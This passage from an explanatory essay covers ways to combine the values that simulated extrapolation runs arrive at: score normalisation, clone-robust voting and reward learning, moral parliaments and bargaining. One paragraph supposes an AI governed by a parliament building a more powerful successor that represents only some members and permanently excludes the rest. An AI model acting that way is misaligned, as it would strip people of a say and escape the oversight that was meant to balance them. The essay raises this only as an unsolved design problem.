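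Cotton-Barratt and colleagues also offer two mathematical arguments. The first starts from the idea that a theory has no influence if it scores all options equally. They measure any other theory's influence by its distance from the nearest theory with no influence. With two options, each theory can be plotted as a point whose coordinates are its two scores, and theories with no influence lie on the diagonal. The point (−4, 1) is about 3.5 units from the diagonal and (3, 4) is about 0.7 units from it, so the first theory has five times as much influence. With *n* options, the distance is √*n* × σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the theory's scores, so theories have equal influence when their scores have equal variance.

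This conclusion assumes that we measure distance in a straight line. If we instead add up the differences in each option's score, the same argument supports normalising by mean absolute deviation. If we use only the largest difference, it supports normalising by range. Straight-line distance is attractive because it treats all directions alike, but Cotton-Barratt and colleagues acknowledge that it is not obviously the right measure.

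Their second argument uses voting power, the chance that one vote changes the result when nobody knows how others will vote. If we know nothing about the other theories' scores and give one theory a tiny amount of extra credence, the chance that this reverses the order of two options is proportional to the gap between that theory's scores for them. For this chance to be the same on average for all theories, they must all have the same mean absolute difference between the scores they give to pairs of options.

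However, a reversal matters more when the gap is large. Multiplying the chance of a reversal by the size of the gap gives the gap squared, and the average squared gap between options is proportional to the variance. Extra credence therefore has the same expected benefit for theories with equal variance. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues consider this version more natural. They tentatively favour variance normalisation because it is the only method that both arguments support.

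The second argument assumes that no option is more likely than another to score well, and that one option being available does not make another more likely to be. Neither assumption fits extrapolation well. Runs that start from the same person would probably share many values, so the chosen option would often score well on an endpoint close to the others and seldom on an unusual one, even if their variances were equal. Similar options, such as two versions of a vaccine programme, would also tend to be available together.

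### Is equal say the right aim?

Sepielli (2013), in *Moral uncertainty and the principle of equity among moral theories*, objects that Lockhart's principle is arbitrary and can assign moral values inconsistently. Sepielli also objects that the principle can make the ranking of two actions depend on which other actions are available, and that it can recommend a course of action that another dominates.

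The first three problems arise largely because Lockhart rescales the scores for each decision. Suppose the laboratory votes separately on three small projects. Each project is worth 1 to two of the groups and −3 to the third, and a different group loses each time. Rejecting a project is worth 0. Range normalisation gives the better option 1 and the worse one 0 at every endpoint, because each decision has only two options. A gain of 1 then counts as much as a loss of 3. Any two groups have more than half the weight, so all three projects pass. Each group ends up with 1 + 1 − 3 = −1, when rejecting all three would have left it with 0.

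Cotton-Barratt and colleagues prove that any method that rescales scores for each decision can also produce cycles. With only two options, rescaling leaves only which option each endpoint prefers, so the method amounts to a majority vote, which produced the cycle in the laboratory.

They therefore prefer to rescale once, across all the decisions someone might face. This also answers an objection in Sepielli's (2006) *Review of Ted Lockhart, Moral Uncertainty and Its Consequences*, that Lockhart treats theories equally even when they have different amounts at stake. For example, telling a lie may be a minor matter for a utilitarian and a serious one for a Kantian, and a single rescaling preserves that difference.

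But rescaling across all possible decisions requires a probability for each. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues use the decision-maker's "fundamental prior", a fixed starting distribution that does not change as she learns more. They accept that people would often have little idea where a given option falls among all possible options. Their proposal can still stand, since it is meant to define the correct choice rather than give people a practical method. But an AI would need a practical method, and its designers would have to supply the prior or a procedure for choosing it.

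A more basic objection is that theories, unlike people, can't be treated unfairly. If a theory treats a decision as unimportant, we should represent it that way. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues disagree among themselves about whether giving theories equal say reflects how they really compare. They think it can still be useful when there is no fact about how theories compare, or when the true comparison would give extreme theories too much influence.

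This is a good reply if endpoints are read as claims, because they then stand for parties who can be treated unfairly. If endpoints are read as evidence, whether the reply is good depends on whether there is a fact about how much is at stake for each endpoint. If there is, giving the endpoints equal variance could discard evidence about which option is best.

### When the choice of scale decides the result

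The equal-say arguments rule out some statistics, but those that remain can still disagree. Suppose endpoint X has 48 percent of the weight and endpoint Y has 52 percent, and they score four options as follows:

| Endpoint | a | b | c | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Y | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Both endpoints have a range of 1, so under range normalisation b (which always ties with c) beats a by 0.52 to 0.48. Under variance normalisation, a wins. X's standard deviation is 0.433 and Y's is 0.5, so a gets 0.48 / 0.433 = 1.11 and b gets 0.52 / 0.5 = 1.04. X gives only one option in four a high score, so its scores are less spread out, and rescaling enlarges the gap between that option and the others.

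Removing d, which scores 0 under both endpoints, makes each endpoint's standard deviation 0.471, and b then wins under variance normalisation by 1.10 to 1.02. The next table gives the results for all six methods, each of which divides the weight of X or Y by its statistic for that endpoint's scores.

| Statistic set equal | Totals for a and b, with d | Winner | Totals for a and b, without d | Winner |
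|---|---|---|---|---|
| Range | 0.48, 0.52 | b | 0.48, 0.52 | b |
| Max-mean | 0.64, 1.04 | b | 0.72, 1.56 | b |
| Mean-min | 1.92, 1.04 | a | 1.44, 0.78 | a |
| Variance | 1.11, 1.04 | a | 1.02, 1.10 | b |
| Mean absolute deviation | 1.92, 1.04 | a | 1.44, 1.56 | b |
| Mean absolute difference | 0.96, 0.78 | a | 0.72, 0.78 | b |

Removing d changes the winner under all three methods that did best in Cotton-Barratt and colleagues' cases. Option d does not affect range normalisation, but adding other options can change its result. If we add a fifth option that Y scores −9 and X scores 0, the gap between Y's scores for b and a is only a tenth of Y's range, and a wins by 0.948 to 0.52.

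The statistic to set equal and the options to calculate it over are therefore both arbitrary choices. Designers who knew the endpoints' scores could use either choice to get the winner they wanted. A fixed prior over all possible options would prevent them from changing the scale by adding or removing an option in a particular decision. But they would still have to choose the prior, including whether b and c should count as two options or share the weight of one.

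## What happens when many endpoints or options are near-copies?

Options b and c in the last example could count as two options or as one. The same question arises for near-copy endpoints, but the remedies are different.

Duplicate endpoints inflate a view's weight. Suppose 55 runs prefer option x to option y, and 45 prefer y, but 20 of the 55 started from the same day in Fred's life, went through the same arguments in the same order, and differed only in random numbers. If those 20 count as one run, x has 36 votes and y wins with 45. A different voting rule would not help, because plurality, Borda and pairwise majority all follow the majority when there are two options.

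Duplicate options leave the weights alone but change the menu, and here the choice of rule matters a great deal.

Both problems arise at once if each run proposes its own favourite plan. The 55 runs might propose 55 slightly different versions of x, and the 45 runs 45 versions of y. Under plurality, every plan gets one vote. Now suppose each run ranks all the plans on its own side above all those on the other. Under Borda, each x plan earns 55 × 45 = 2,475 points for beating y plans, and each y plan earns 45 × 55 = 2,475 points for beating x plans. The x side has more voters, but each y plan has more opposing plans to beat, and the two effects cancel exactly. The winner therefore depends only on how the runs rank nearly identical plans against each other.

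### How a copy changes the winner

In 1987 the economist Nicolaus Tideman defined a set of options as clones if no voter ranks any other option between them. A voting rule is independent of clones if removing one clone never changes whether the winner comes from the set, or whether any particular option outside it wins. *From Independence of Clones to Composition Consistency* (Berker, Casacuberta and colleagues, 2025) reports that Tideman once won a school election after nominating his opponent's best friend.

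Borda is not independent of clones. With only x and y on the list, x wins by 55 points to 45. Now add y′, a copy of y that every run ranks just below y:

- 55 runs rank x, y, y′
- 45 runs rank y, y′, x

x earns 55 × 2 = 110 points, and y earns 55 × 1 + 45 × 2 = 145, so y wins. No run has changed its mind about x and y. One such copy can overcome any majority for x smaller than two thirds, and nine copies can overcome any majority smaller than 10/11, or about 91 percent.

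Plurality usually harms options that have copies, because the copies split the vote. In Oregon's 1934 election for governor, Peter Zimmerman lost the Republican primary to Joe Dunne and then ran as an independent. Zimmerman got 95,519 votes and Dunne 86,923, so the Democrat, Charles Martin, won with 116,677.

The original laboratory example has the same structure. All three groups rank B and C next to each other, so the vaccines and the safeguards for the distant future are clones by Tideman's definition. Runs with 55 percent of the weight rank both above A, but their first choices split 35 to 20, so A wins under plurality with 45 percent. If either B or C were missing, the other would beat A. The two programmes have little in common, but they count as clones because the definition depends only on how voters rank the options.

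### Rules that ignore exact copies

Tideman also proposed a rule called ranked pairs, which works as follows:

1. List the pairwise contests in order, from the largest margin of victory to the smallest.
2. Accept each result in turn, but skip any that would form a cycle with results already accepted.
3. Choose the option that comes out on top of the resulting ranking.

In the laboratory's cycle, A beats B 80 to 20, B beats C 65 to 35, and C beats A 55 to 45. Ranked pairs accepts the first two results and skips the third, so A wins. Borda also chooses A. But if we add C′, a copy that every run ranks just below C, Borda switches to C, which now scores 1.90 to A's 1.70. Ranked pairs still chooses A. It accepts C over C′, then A over B, then B over both C and C′, and skips the wins of C and C′ over A. The copy doesn't change the winner because its results against A and B are the same as C's.

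Delemazure (2026) notes in *Independence of Approximate Clones* that the first version of ranked pairs was not quite independent of clones, and that a later refinement fixed this. Two other clone-independent rules are Schulze's method, which also uses margins of victory, and instant-runoff voting, which repeatedly eliminates the option with the fewest first places. Among random rules, the maximal lottery is unaffected by exact copies. In the laboratory's cycle, it gives C a 60 percent chance with or without C′ on the list.

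Independence of clones doesn't ensure that the best of the clones wins. Berker and colleagues show this with twelve voters and two clones, a1 and a2:

| Voters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 3 | a1, a2, b, c |
| 2 | a2, a1, b, c |
| 4 | b, c, a2, a1 |
| 3 | c, a2, a1, b |

Instant-runoff voting eliminates a2, then c, then b, and elects a1, although nine of the twelve voters prefer a2 to a1. A stronger condition, composition consistency, rules this out. It requires a rule to give the same result when applied in two stages, first to choose among the sets of clones, with each set treated as a single option, and then to choose within the winning set. The choice between clones matters for an AI if two versions of a plan look alike but one has a serious flaw. Berker and colleagues find that most of the well-known clone-independent rules fail the condition, but that one variant of ranked pairs meets it.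 They also describe a modification that makes any rule meet the condition, provided the rule treats all options alike.

### Copies that are not quite exact

Two options are not clones if even one run ranks another option between them, so exact clones would be rare with thousands of runs.

Delemazure measures how close two options are to being clones by the share of voters who rank something between them, or by the average number of options each voter ranks between them. These measures can give different results. If nine of ten voters rank two options side by side and the tenth puts 98 others between them, the share is 0.1 but the average is 9.8.

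Rules that handle exact clones can fail when the clones are very slightly inexact. One of Delemazure's examples, with specific numbers, has 2,026 voters, and all but 13 rank options a and b side by side. The contests come out as follows:

- a beats b by 2,006 votes
- b beats c by 12
- c beats a by 8
- a beats d by 4
- d beats b by 2
- c and d tie

Ranked pairs accepts the first two results, skips c's win over a, and elects a. Without b, it accepts c's win over a and elects c. Without a, it elects d. So a wins only because its near-copy b is on the list. Delemazure proves that with four or more options, ranked pairs, Schulze's method and instant-runoff voting can all fail in this way, however close the two options are to being clones.

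Such failures may be uncommon. If there is a Condorcet winner, at least one of any two near-copies is a loser, and removing that loser cannot change the result under a Condorcet method. Delemazure also examined Scottish local elections, small deliberating juries and figure-skating judges, and found that the closer two candidates were to being clones, the less often removing one changed the winner, especially under clone-independent rules. Clone-independent rules therefore protect reasonably well against accidental near-copies, but less well against someone who designs options to exploit small margins.

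### Giving options a size

MacAskill tried to repair Borda by adding a measure over options, which gives each option a size, with copies sharing the size of one option. An option's score from each endpoint is the total size of the options ranked below it minus the total size of those ranked above it.

Suppose 60 runs rank A, B, C and 40 rank B, C, A. If each option has size 1, B wins with 80 points to A's 40:

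- A: 60 × 2 − 40 × 2 = 40
- B: 60 × (1 − 1) + 40 × 2 = 80

We now add three copies of A that are exactly as good as A according to every run. If each copy also has size 1, B's score falls to 60 × (1 − 4) + 40 × (1 + 4) = 20, and A wins. If the four versions of A have size ¼ each, B's score returns to 80, and B wins.

Sharing size between copies does not fix the earlier example with x, y and y′, however. If y and y′ have size ½ each, x scores 55 × 1 − 45 × 1 = 10, but y scores 55 × (½ − 1) + 45 × (½ + 1) = 40. This happens because every run ranks y above its copy, and a ranking cannot show that the difference is trivial. A measure therefore works well only when endpoints treat copies as ties, or when something other than the rankings shows how small the difference is.

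Tarsney objects that it looks extremely difficult to define a measure in a principled and general way without reaching "wildly implausible practical conclusions". In the laboratory example, vaccines against influenza and against coronaviruses could count as two options of size 1 or as two halves of one option. If size depended on how many ways there are to carry out a plan, a plan that could start on any day of the year would be 365 times as large as one with a fixed start date. A designer can choose sensible sizes for a short list of options, but can't derive them from the endpoints.

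### Near-copies in reward learning

Developers who train reward models face the same problem, because these models rank responses roughly as the Borda count does. Halpern and colleagues point out that a language model may express one answer in many wordings, and that the number of wordings in the data partly depends on how the developers sampled and filtered responses.

Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, prove that the standard training method is not robust to near-copies, and propose a weighted version that is. They represent each response as a point in a space, so that similar responses lie close together. A response's weight, *w*, is the share of the space that lies nearer to it than to any other response in the data. Each comparison between two responses then counts in proportion to the product of their weights. The trained model ranks responses by a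 weighted form of the Borda count:

score order of *a* = order of Σ *w*(*b*) × P(*a* over *b*), summed over all responses *b*

They illustrate the weights with responses at three corners of a square, weighted 37.5, 25 and 37.5 percent. Adding a near-copy beside the third response lowers the first two weights only slightly, to 34 and 24 percent. The third response and its copy share the remaining 42 percent.

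Procaccia and colleagues prove that adding a response changes the existing scores by as little as we like if it is close enough to a response already in the data. The near-copy also gets almost the same score as the original. The proof assumes that each annotator's scores vary smoothly across responses, and that the comparisons accurately reflect how often people prefer each response to each of the others. Developers must also choose how to represent responses as points, how to measure the distance between them, and which space of possible responses to divide up.

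Procaccia and colleagues tested the method on descriptions of Paris written by a language model, which also simulated annotators who valued food, art and romance to different degrees. Adding near-copies changed the topic with the highest average score from romance to art under standard training, but barely changed the averages under weighted training. This shows that the problem can occur and that the method can fix it, but they do not claim to know how common the problem is in real data.

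The method also corrects only for duplicate options. If 20 annotators were copies of one another, their judgments would still count 20 times.

### Grouping similar endpoints

The obvious remedy for duplicate endpoints is to group similar ones and give each group one vote. But the result can depend on how similar endpoints must be to belong together. Suppose five endpoints differ only in how much they care about the distant future, on a scale from 0 to 100. Those at 0 and 20 favour x, and those at 50, 60 and 70 favour y. Put neighbouring endpoints in the same group if the gap between them is no larger than some cut-off:

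| Cut-off | Groups for x | Groups for y | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 | 3 | y wins |
| 15 | 2 | 1 | x wins |
| 25 | 1 | 1 | tie |

A different measure of distance, such as how many practical decisions two endpoints would lead to different choices on, could change the groups again. Also, if each group gets one vote, a group reached by a single run counts as much as one reached by 40.

Leaving endpoints ungrouped can be just as arbitrary. Tarsney notes that if we distinguish moral theories finely enough, a person may spread her credence over thousands of them, and even her favourite will have only a tiny share. If the 80 runs in groups 1 and 2 ended in 80 slightly different sets of values, while group 3's 20 runs all ended in the same set, a rule that picks the endpoint with the most weight would choose group 3's.

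Berriaud and Wattenhofer (2025), in *Clone-Robust Weights in Metric Spaces*, avoid sharp boundaries between groups. They consider benchmarks that test AI models on many tasks, some of which overlap. Each task acts as a voter, but the tasks need not have equal weight. Their method assigns the same voting power to every point within a radius *r* of at least one voter, then divides each point's power equally among the voters within that radius.

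Take three endpoints at 0, 1 and 10 on a line. With *r* = 2, the endpoint at 0 reaches from −2 to 2, and the endpoint at 1 reaches from −1 to 3. Each has a stretch of length 1 to itself and shares a stretch of length 3, so each gets 1 + 3/2 = 2.5. The endpoint at 10 shares nothing and gets 4. The weights depend on the radius:

| Radius | Endpoint at 0 | Endpoint at 1 | Endpoint at 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
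| 0.5 | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| 2 | 28% | 28% | 44% |
| 20 | 31% | 30% | 39% |

If the radius is small, the near-copies count as unrelated, and if it is very large, all three endpoints count as near-copies. Berriaud and Wattenhofer prove that in ordinary Euclidean space, their method gives near-copies nearly equal weights, and that adding a near-copy barely changes the weights of voters more than 2*r* away. They criticise Procaccia and colleagues' weights for lacking the first property. In the square, for example, the third response keeps only 2.5 percent while its copy gets 39.5 percent. But they leave the choice of distance to the user, so designers still have to use their own judgment, though the method makes that judgment explicit.

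### When frequency is information

Merging similar endpoints may also throw away evidence. If many different routes lead to the same values, those values may be robust, meaning Fred would probably reach them however he reflected. But the endpoints may also be similar because the procedure sampled one route too often. Designers cannot distinguish these explanations just by counting runs, so they would have to look at where the runs came from.

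Suppose 70 of 100 runs end in the same view, and that 80 of the runs started from Fred at fifty and 20 from Fred at twenty. The 70 could be made up in different ways:

| Case | From Fred at fifty | From Fred at twenty | Share if both ages count equally |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust to starting age | 56 of 80 (70%) | 14 of 20 (70%) | 70% |
| Dependent on starting age | 68 of 80 (85%) | 2 of 20 (10%) | 47.5% |

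In the dependent case, the view has a large majority only because the designers started most runs at fifty. They could make the same comparison for the order of arguments and also start some runs from a rival view. If those runs move to the common view, and runs that start there stay, its frequency is not just a result of where the runs began.

A view could pass these tests without being correct, because runs from many starting points would also reach and stay at a dogma that is easy to adopt and hard to question. Designers would need to check whether the runs that reach a view can still understand the best arguments against it, and whether correcting a false reason for the view changes their conclusion.

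Whether to merge endpoints also depends on what they stand for. If they are evidence, 20 runs with the same history provide little more evidence than one, because correlated runs have a small effective number of votes. If they represent people's claims to have their values counted, the number of people matters. Running one simulation of Fred 20 times gives him no more of a claim than running it once. But if 20 people independently arrive at the same values, merging their endpoints would take away 19 of their votes.

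## How does a moral parliament reach a decision?

A moral parliament gives each endpoint seats in proportion to its weight and lets imagined delegates negotiate before they vote. The rules discussed so far turn rankings or scores directly into a result, but in a parliament an endpoint's delegates can give way on one question in return for something they value more.

Bostrom (2009) described the moral parliament in a blog post, *Moral uncertainty – towards a solution?*. He had been working on the problem with the philosopher Toby Ord, and called the parliament a metaphor that was probably not exactly correct but might point in the right direction. Newberry and Ord (2021) gave the first formal account in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*.

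### From seats to outcome

With endpoints in place of moral theories, Newberry and Ord's procedure works as follows:

1. Seats: each endpoint gets delegates in proportion to its weight. In the laboratory, groups 1, 2 and 3 get 45, 35 and 20 of 100 seats.
2. Motions: someone decides which questions the parliament will consider and which options to list. Newberry and Ord leave this to common sense.
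3. Bargaining: delegates can trade votes on one motion for votes on another, propose new options, or agree to support a compromise.
4. Vote: each delegate votes for one option on each motion.
5. Outcome: the option with the most votes wins. But the delegates believe that an option with 30 percent of the votes has a 30 percent chance of winning.

Newberry and Ord use the name "proportional chances voting" for the method that the delegates believe will decide the vote. It amounts to a random ballot, in which one vote is drawn at random and the option it supports wins. They avoid the usual name, random dictatorship, because after bargaining the drawn vote may be for a compromise instead of one delegate's favourite.

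### Why the delegates expect a lottery

Suppose group 1 has 51 seats and group 2 has 49, with the scores from the close-second version. If the delegates know that the majority decides, group 1 votes for A and gets 10 points. B is worth only 6 to group 1, so group 2 can offer nothing better on this motion. If the delegates instead expect a random ballot, group 1 faces a 49 percent chance of C, which it scores 0. The ballot is then worth 5.1 points to group 1 and 4.9 to group 2, so both do better by agreeing on B.

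With the original seats, a plain random ballot chooses A with probability 45 percent, C with 35 percent and B with 20 percent. In the close-second version, the random ballot is worth 0.45 × 10 + 0.20 × 6 = 5.7 to group 1. The table compares it with choosing B for certain, on each group's own scale.

| Group | Random ballot, close second | B for certain, close second | Random ballot, distant second | B for certain, distant second |
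|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.7 | 6 | 4.7 | 1 |
| 2 | 4.7 | 6 | 3.7 | 1 |
| 3 | 2.7 | 10 | 2.7 | 10 |

In the close-second version, all three groups would rather have B for certain, but group 1 gains only 0.3 points and would refuse if it scored B below about 5.6. The agreement also has to be binding, because each of groups 1 and 2 would do best by breaking its promise while the other kept its own. Group 1, for example, loses 1.8 points by moving its own votes from A to B and gains 2.1 when group 2 moves its votes from C to B.

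In the distant-second version, groups 1 and 2 both prefer the random ballot to B, and no other mixture of the programmes would help everyone either. Groups 1 and 2 can both gain only if B becomes less likely. For each percentage point that B loses, C has to gain five to compensate group 3, which values C only a fifth as much as B. Four of those five points have to come from A, which makes group 1 worse off. The delegates therefore have no deal to make and vote for their own favourites.

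### Real lotteries and pretended ones

In both Bostrom's version and Newberry and Ord's, the delegates expect a lottery, but the option with the most votes always wins. The philosopher Hilary Greaves describes a parliament whose decision can be a real lottery. In the slides for her talk *The Parliamentary Model of Moral Uncertainty*, she considers someone with 90 percent credence that eating meat is permissible and slightly better than abstaining, and 10 percent credence that it is seriously wrong. Under her version, which uses a formula from bargaining theory, this person should eat meat with 90 percent probability.

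*Efficient democratic decisions via nondeterministic proportional consensus* (Heitzig and Simmons, 2020) also uses real lots, but for groups of people rather than moral theories. In its "MaxParC" method, voters rate each option from 0 to 100. A voter who rates an option 13 will approve it if fewer than 13 percent of voters do not approve it. The method then draws one ballot and, among the options that voter approves, picks the one approved by the most voters.

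Promises under MaxParC are both conditional and binding. In the close-second version, B would be certain to win if groups 1 and 2 each rated it 10 and group 3 rated it 100. If group 2 broke the deal by rating B at 0, group 1's approval would lapse too, and group 1's 45 ballots would again count for A. Two factions can also agree on a compromise that the third dislikes. The compromise then gets their combined share of the probability, and the third faction keeps its own share for its favourite.

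A real lottery may select an option that almost nobody supports. Heitzig and Simmons simulated more than 2.5 million group decisions and measured satisfaction on a scale from 0 percent for a voter's least-preferred option to 100 percent for the favourite. Average satisfaction was about 67 percent under plurality, 61 percent under MaxParC and 57 percent under a plain random ballot. They recommend lotteries mainly for everyday decisions, where good and bad luck even out over time. The laboratory's ten-year commitment is closer to a one-off decision, where luck has less chance to even out.

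A pretended lottery avoids this risk, and in the close-second version it does no harm, because B gets all 100 votes. But in the distant-second version, A is certain to win with 45 votes. Groups 2 and 3 expected a 55 percent chance that one of their favourites would win, but neither does. Both groups rank A last, so if they had known how the parliament really decides, they could have combined their 55 votes on B or C. When the delegates reach no deal, the procedure is therefore plurality voting among delegates who do not know that they should combine their votes.

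The result can be much worse when several plans are nearly identical. Suppose 88 delegates divide evenly among eight similar plans, giving each plan 11 votes, while 12 delegates support a plan that the other 88 consider disastrous. Delegates who expect a lottery have little reason to unite behind one of the similar plans, because the disastrous plan would still have a 12 percent chance of winning. But under the actual rule, the plan with the most votes wins, so the disastrous plan beats each of the others by 12 votes to 11. Newberry and Ord see an advantage in not having to decide whether 90 utilitarian delegates represent one theory or ten. The parliament can avoid that decision when all 90 want the same option, but not when they split among similar ones.

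Newberry and Ord accept that real politicians would see through the deception, at least over time, and stipulate that their imagined delegates do not. This stipulation works if we only have to calculate what deceived delegates would do. It is harder to defend if the delegates are detailed simulations of a person, as in Muehlhauser and Williamson's proposal. The simulated people might work out the truth, and the designers would have to deceive the people whose values they want to learn.

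### How a minority spends its influence

Bostrom illustrates the parliament with someone who has 10 percent credence in total utilitarianism and 90 percent in egoism. This person might give part of their income to reducing existential risk and otherwise live selfishly. The utilitarian delegates get their way on the question they consider most important by giving up their influence on the others.

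Suppose a minority with 10 of the 100 seats faces ten motions. Winning any of the first nine is worth 1 point to either side, while winning the tenth is worth 20 to the minority and 0.5 to the majority. If each side votes for what it wants and a random ballot decides each motion, the minority expects 0.1 × 29 = 2.9 points and the majority 0.9 × 9.5 = 8.55. If the minority instead concedes the first nine motions in return for the tenth, it gets 20 points and the majority gets 9. Both sides gain, and nobody has to compare their scales. The minority's points matter only relative to each other, so multiplying them all by 1,000 would not increase its influence.

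Greaves gives an example with equal credence in utilitarianism and a common-sense morality. One choice is whether to kill one person or let two die, and the other is whether to donate to reducing existential risk or to needy people nearby. Common-sense morality is mainly concerned with not killing, and utilitarianism with where the money goes. Each package below shows the utilitarian score first:

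| | Kill one | Let two die |
|---|---|---|
| Donate to reduce existential risk | 10, −10 | 9, 9 |
| Donate to local people in need | −9, −9 | −10, 10 |

A random ballot between the two theories' favourite packages is worth 0 to each theory, whereas letting two people die and donating to reduce existential risk is worth 9 to each.

But delegates can use their influence this way only when they have something to trade. *Polymath-style attack on the Parliamentary Model for moral uncertainty*, a 2014 discussion on the forum LessWrong, raised the case of a single decision between two options. According to one theory, A is vastly worse than B, while according to a slightly more probable theory, A is a tiny bit better. A parliament would apparently choose A. One participant suggested that delegates bargain before they know which decisions will arise. Another suggested adding dummy motions that the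 delegates believe are real.

The same difficulty affects Newberry and Ord's main example, in which Kira chooses between pork pie, linguine with clams, and lentil curry. Her parliament has 40 delegates for a view that counts only human welfare, 30 for one that also counts pigs but not clams, 10 for one that counts all animals, and 20 for an absolute ban on pork. Newberry and Ord think the parliament would most plausibly choose the curry, because no delegate strongly objects to it. But Kira would enjoy the curry least, so the 40 human-welfare delegates rank it last and consider any lottery over the three dishes at least as good. They have no reason to vote for the curry unless they get something in return on another motion.

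### Are the other rules parliaments too?

Newberry and Ord claim that a parliament is also a general framework, in which other approaches to moral uncertainty differ only in their rules of procedure:

- Following the theory with the highest credence gives absolute power to the party with the most seats.
- Choosing the option most likely to be permissible is approval voting, without deals or strategic voting.
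- Maximising expected choiceworthiness is range voting, in which delegates score every option and the highest total wins, again without deals or strategy.

Different ways of putting scores on one scale then become different limits on the scores that delegates may give. Borda fits this pattern too, because its delegates must award fixed numbers of points. Newberry and Ord acknowledge that the idea may seem to add little if every approach is a parliament, but they reply that the comparison lets philosophers use what is known about voting systems. They leave it to others to prove which parliaments are equivalent to which rules.

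They also argue that a parliament is better at finding compromises. Suppose two theories with equal credence score one option 10 and 0, another 0 and 10, and a third 4 and 4. No weighted sum selects the third, whatever multipliers we use. A parliament could select it under some rules, but not under proportional chances voting, where both sides would prefer an even lottery between the first two options, worth 5 to each side. If the third option were worth 6 to each, both sides would accept it, but a weighted sum with equal multipliers would also select it. The parliament's advantage in such cases is that it can find the compromise without multipliers.

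### Attempts to fill in the rules

Bostrom acknowledged gaps in his model in a comment reproduced in the 2014 discussion. He wanted to rule out blackmail between delegates but had no full definition of it, and he had no rule for setting the agenda. Newberry and Ord admit that a complete specification might be about as hard as working out the ideal form of government.

One participant in the 2014 discussion proposed 100 delegates who know each other's scores and vote on ten bills in a fixed order. Others pointed out that the order would affect which trades were possible, and that the value of one bill can depend on whether another has passed. For example, someone who opposes eating people but not cows would change their mind about a ban on eating people if the parliament had just declared that cows are people.

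Other participants preferred to replace the debate with a bargaining formula that starts from the random ballot. The result would then depend on how good the compromise is. Two theories would choose a compromise that gives each of them 99 percent of what it could get, but they would toss a coin between their favourites if the compromise gave each only 1 percent. The starting point is also open to dispute. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019) note in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty* that theories bargain only metaphorically, so there is no obvious fact about what would happen if they failed to agree.

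A participant who had discussed the model at two workshops described a problem they had been unable to solve. An AI run by a parliament might consider building a more powerful successor that represents only some of the current members. Those members would vote in favour, and if they had enough votes, they could exclude the others permanently. This matters for value extrapolation because one of the options may be a goal for the AI's successor.

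Ouwerx, Forster and Ragoler designed an "automated parliament" to answer moral questions. Each delegate consists of three AI models. A generator writes an answer in line with the delegate's theory, a modifier revises the other delegates' answers, and an evaluator scores every final answer from 0 to 1. The delegates are meant to believe that proportional chances voting will decide the outcome, but the answer with the highest weighted sum of scores wins. So the final choice is closer to maximizing expected choiceworthiness than to voting.

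The test covered only the evaluators. Three chatbots received 40 answers to moral questions as examples, with human scores for deontology, utilitarianism and virtue ethics, and then scored 20 new answers. Their total squared errors were 35 to 72 percent lower than those of chatbots that had received no examples and gave each answer a single score. Much of this improvement may be due to the examples, or to the other chatbots' use of a single score, which can't match three different human scores. The test does not show whether AI delegates would find good compromises.

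### A lottery inside a single model

An AI system that makes many decisions can approximate a random ballot without drawing a new ballot each time. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, consider a model that repeatedly chooses between two options. They assume that each person's score for an option is a weighted sum of its features. If *d* is the difference in features between the two options and *θ* the model's parameters, the model's "impact" is

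impact(*θ*) = average over decisions of *d* × (P(first option) − ½), where P(first option) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*d*·*θ*))

If we multiply each feature's impact by a person's weight for that feature and add up the results, we get that person's average gain compared with tossing a coin for every decision.

Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that a single set of parameters can have exactly the same expected impact as a random dictatorship if that impact lies inside the range the model can produce. If it lies on the edge of that range, the model can only come arbitrarily close.

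Suppose a model has one feature, and 60 percent of the weight belongs to people who want more of it and 40 percent to people who want less. The options differ by 1 unit of the feature in half the decisions and by 3 units in the other half. A random dictatorship picks the option with more of the feature 60 percent of the time in both kinds of decision. A model with *θ* ≈ 0.163 picks it about 54 percent of the time when the difference is 1 unit and 62 percent when it is 3. Everyone's average gain is the same under both methods, even though the probabilities in each kind of decision differ.

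The single model still makes random choices, and it matches only the average over many decisions, which helps little when there is just one laboratory to direct. It also copies a random ballot, without bargaining. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that the loss of total welfare can be arbitrarily large, for instance when a small group cares intensely about something that a large majority weakly opposes. They did not find this pattern in four sets of real human choices, about kidney allocation, food donations, chatbot responses and trolley problems. If it did arise, the small group's delegates in a parliament could offer the majority something in return.

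## What does bargaining choose, and what if it fails?

Delegates who have something to offer each other can often strike several different deals, and a moral parliament has no fixed rule for picking one. Bargaining theory supplies formulas for this. The field began with *The Bargaining Problem* (1950) by the mathematician John Nash. In one of its examples, Bill and Jack can swap belongings but have no money. Nash's solution picks the swap with the highest product of their gains. Bill gives up a book, a whip, a ball and a bat in return for a pen, a toy and a knife. He gains 12 points on his own scale and Jack gains 5 on his, for a product of 60.

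A bargaining problem consists of the set of scores the parties could reach by agreement, including by agreeing to hold a lottery, and the disagreement point, which is the score each party gets without a deal. Any party can refuse, so a deal has to give everyone at least their disagreement score.

### Nash's formula

For endpoints with different weights, the Nash solution is the option or lottery *o* that maximises

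(*s*₁(*o*) − *d*₁)^*w*₁ × (*s*₂(*o*) − *d*₂)^*w*₂ × … × (*s*ₙ(*o*) − *d*ₙ)^*w*ₙ

Here *s*₁(*o*) is the first endpoint's score for *o*, *d*₁ is its score if bargaining fails, and *w*₁ is its weight. Nash's original version gives all parties the same weight. Kıbrıs (2008), in *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision*, sets out the four conditions behind it:

- Pareto optimality: no other available deal is better for one party and at least as good for the rest.
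- Symmetry: parties in exactly the same position get the same score.
- Scale invariance: changing the unit or the zero point of a party's scores does not change the deal.
- Contraction independence: if some options turn out to be unavailable but the agreed one remains, the parties keep it.

Only Nash's original rule meets all four conditions, and the weighted versions meet all except symmetry. Many writers call the last condition "independence of irrelevant alternatives", but it differs from Arrow's condition of that name. Nash's condition applies when the list of options shrinks, while Arrow's applies when the endpoints change their rankings.

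With two parties, the proof takes four steps:

1. Rescale the scores so that both parties get 0 if bargaining fails, and so that the deal with the highest product gives each of them 1. Scale invariance permits this.
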